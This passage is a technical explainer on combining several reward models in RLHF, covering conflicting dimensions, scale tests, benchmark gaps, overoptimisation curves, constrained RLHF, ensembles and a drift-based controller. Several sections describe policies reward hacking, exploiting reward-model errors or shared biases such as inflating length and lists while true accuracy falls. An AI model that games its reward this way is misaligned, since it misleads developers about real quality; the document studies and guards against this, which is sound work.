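Suppose the dimensions conflict in 14% of pairs, and the merged reward agrees with people on 80% of the others. If better weights raise accuracy on the conflicting pairs from 50% to 70%, overall accuracy rises only from 75.8% to 78.6%. With 1,000 test pairs, each overall figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a large gain on the conflicting pairs can be hard to detect in overall accuracy.

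It also helps to divide the conflicting pairs by which response people preferred. If the reward is right 90% of the time when people chose the more helpful response but only 30% of the time when they chose the more harmless one, it gives helpfulness too much weight, which an average of 60% would not show.

### Shifting and rescaling the scores

The developer can then test the merged reward by adding a constant to all the scores on one dimension for one prompt. The merged ranking should stay the same.

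One test is to add a constant to every response's score on one dimension and check whether the ranking changes. A weighted sum passes, but the minimum rule, which ranks responses by their lowest score, can fail. Suppose one response scores 3 and 1 on two dimensions and another scores 2 and 2. The minimum rule ranks the second response higher. If we add 3 to both responses' scores on the second dimension, the first response has 3 and 4, the second has 2 and 5, and the rule ranks the first higher.

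Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models for the same task. They added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))², which pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero. This makes the models' constants comparable. However, a score of zero then means "average for this pair" rather than "acceptable", so a rule with a minimum standard still needs a reference response.

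The second change is to multiply all the scores on one dimension by 2 and repeat the whole procedure, including any standardisation or fitting of weights. If the ranking changes noticeably, the merged reward depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Rescaling without repeating the later steps measures how much a calibration error would matter. If changing one scale by 25% this way reverses many of the conflicting pairs, the developer needs a more precise estimate of that scale.

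### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Public benchmarks mostly measure ranking accuracy. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model can pick the one correct response out of four, across five kinds of task that include mathematics, factuality and safety. For the instruction-following questions, the researchers checked that obeying the instruction had not made the response worse in other ways. That check isolates one skill, but it also removes the conflicts between dimensions that a merging rule has to resolve.

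Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which matters for training with a KL penalty. *RewardBench 2* tests this in its sixth task, Ties, which uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The task checks whether the gap in score between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The model with the best overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with an average of 80.5 scored 90.6.

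A benchmark's responses may also differ from the policy's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can then be misleading, because training applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses. The developer should therefore sample test pairs from the starting policy and, if possible, from a later checkpoint. Malik and colleagues report that a reward model can give much worse results after RLHF if its base model comes from a different family than the policy's, even with a high benchmark score.

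Errors also differ in how much they affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified class of policies that a wrong reward for a response has little effect if the policy almost never produces that response. Underrating a mediocre but common response can even speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on it. Their measures, which weight ranking errors by likely harm, usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak, so a merged reward still needs a trial with the actual policy.

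### Plotting each dimension as optimisation increases

Best-of-n sampling needs the least compute of any such trial. The developer samples n responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest merged reward, and scores it separately on each dimension. Repeating this for n = 2, 4, 8 and so on shows how those scores change as selection becomes stronger. Eisenstein and colleagues give log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is 3.2 for n = 64.

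Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further than best-of-n sampling does, so a reward that passes a best-of-n trial can still fail in training. A summary post on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. The two methods therefore need separate plots.

During training, the developer should plot the score from each dimension's reward model beside the score from an evaluator that the policy was not trained against. The combination helps to locate the fault:

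| Training reward model | Independent evaluator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Responses are improving on this dimension |
| Rises | Falls | The policy is exploiting errors in this reward model |
| Falls | Falls | The merged reward is trading this dimension away |
| Falls | Rises | The two models measure different things |

If the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, the developer should improve the model or strengthen the KL penalty. If the merged reward rises because gains on other dimensions outweigh a loss on one, the developer should change the weights or choose a rule that limits how much those gains can offset the loss.

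The total reward can hide both problems. In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, it rose sharply while accuracy collapsed. They saw the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions with citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, equal weights raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. When they trained with ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated, all three rose. But ArmoRM also supplied the test scores, so training and evaluation may share the same errors.

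Yuan and colleagues also counted how many mathematics answers were wrong but earned full marks for format and length. Separate averages cannot show this, because if accuracy and format both average 50%, half the answers may meet both criteria and half meet neither, or every answer may meet exactly one.

Developers can test whether the weights work as intended by increasing one of them in a short training run. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write process models, which represent workflows. With Qwen2.5 14B, every weighted reward improved pragmatic quality but lowered syntactic quality, whichever dimension had the larger weight. If a trial run shows this pattern, adjusting the weights further is unlikely to give reliable control.

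### Turning points for several rewards

The evaluator's score often rises and then falls during training, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established a common way to study it. A large "gold" reward model labels the training comparisons in place of human raters, so researchers can measure the "true" score throughout training. This design misses cases where the labels differ from what people want.

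When a developer trains on several rewards, the score on one reward at which quality starts to fall can depend on the others. Suppose answers become worse once they exceed 300 words. Training on helpfulness alone might reach that length at a helpfulness score of 5, and training on detail alone might reach it at a detail score of 4. If the developer trains on both, each reward makes answers longer, so quality may start to fall at a helpfulness score of only 3 and a detail score of 2.5.

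Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested two rewards with GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched the real one. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

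They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two separate turning points. They used the values at this peak as targets and trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its target. The algorithm raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its target and lowers the weight, below zero if necessary, when the reward is above its target.

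This method reached a higher evaluation score than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets from the joint surface worked better than targets from the separate turning points, and raising or lowering the targets by 10% reduced the final score.

The results support setting targets jointly, but they don't show how much correlation matters, because Moskovitz and colleagues did not vary it. They chose the evaluation score, an average of six automatic text measures, so that it would fall when either reward was over-optimised. They used the same score to set the targets and judge the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline, adapting it to a learned reward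 model and taking the most cautious of several estimated turning points. It has only one reward, so it doesn't test the interaction between rewards.

Correlations between rewards can also change during training, so targets set early may become out of date. *CorrGRPO* (2026) examines a coding task with one reward for programs that run and another for programs that pass their tests. The share that ran stayed roughly level while the pass rate rose from about 0.36 to 0.54, and the correlation between the rewards generally increased. If 80% of programs run and only those can pass, the same rise in the pass rate would increase the correlation from 0.38 to 0.54.

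Olaleye and colleagues propose logging the rewards for a few dozen steps and estimating their covariances before the main run. They have not tested this check, but it takes little compute and would expose near-duplicate rewards. Repeating it during training would show whether the estimates still hold.

### What ensembles of reward models prevent

An ensemble combines several reward models for the same dimension, in the hope that their errors cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. The 25 models in each combination had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about responses from policies trained with RLHF, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

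The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. When the largest single reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, their choices beat summaries from the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons on average. Averaging the scores of models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of models from different pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%.

The benefit was clearer in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table shows the average score a larger evaluator gave on the helpfulness task as the KL penalty weakens.

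| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning runs, averaged | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining runs, averaged | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The ensemble from different pretraining runs delayed the decline but did not prevent it. It also failed when all the models shared an error. On the helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of responses in the preference data but roughly 50% of responses after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but training for factual consistency produced short summaries with fewer numbers.

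*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion using a gold reward model in place of human labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why ensembles help only to a limited extent. A larger ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' shared bias.

Merging dimensions can make a shared bias worse. If the helpfulness and accuracy models each give lists an undeserved bonus of 0.5, adding their scores gives lists a bonus of 1. A developer can use an ensemble of reward models for each dimension before merging, but agreement among the models does not prove that a score is right. Tracking simple features, such as response length and the share of responses that contain lists, can also help.

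The evaluator can share these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was a larger model trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When they used PaLM-2, which was not trained on that data, they found more reward hacking. Evaluators should therefore be trained on different data and, ideally, have different pretraining, and they should be checked periodically against human comparisons. The evaluations of the log-sigmoid reward and SMORM also relied on models as judges.

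### Monitoring drift between dimensions

Running independent evaluators throughout training is expensive. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, propose a warning signal that uses only the reward model's outputs. Their preference model compares responses on three learned dimensions and can represent cycles. For each dimension l, they compute its share αₗ of the total variance in scores among responses to the same prompt, then measure how far the shares have moved since the start:

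D(t) = Σ αₗ(t) log(αₗ(t)/αₗ(0)).

D is zero if the shares have not changed. If three dimensions start with equal shares and one grows to 60% while the others fall to 20% each, D is 0.15. At 65%, D passes the default threshold of 0.2. A controller then lowers the weight of the dimension that grew, raises the other weights and strengthens the KL penalty.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with and without the controller. An automatic judge compared both versions' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for answer length.

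| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The controlled run kept its gains, but the reported drift doesn't fully explain why. Without the controller, the win rate had fallen by three points by the end of the third epoch, yet D was only 0.11, too low to trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.2. Even a run with the controller's threshold set to 0.4 finished that epoch with a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 52.8% without a controller. Either D rose much higher earlier in training, or some of the difference comes from variation between runs.

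Drift can also be benign. Suppose two dimensions start with equal variance, and training makes nearly every response harmless, which cuts the standard deviation of the harmlessness scores to a quarter. Harmlessness then accounts for 6% of the variance instead of 50%, and D rises to 0.47, even though the policy has improved. The controller would then give more weight to harmlessness, which has little room left to improve. Conversely, if the policy exploits all the reward models at a similar rate, the shares may barely change and D stays low.

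A developer with ordinary reward models can log the same variance shares with almost no extra work. A jump in D is a good reason to run the independent evaluators early, but they should also run on a fixed schedule, even when D is low. If the score on any dimension falls below a minimum set before training, the developer should stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.
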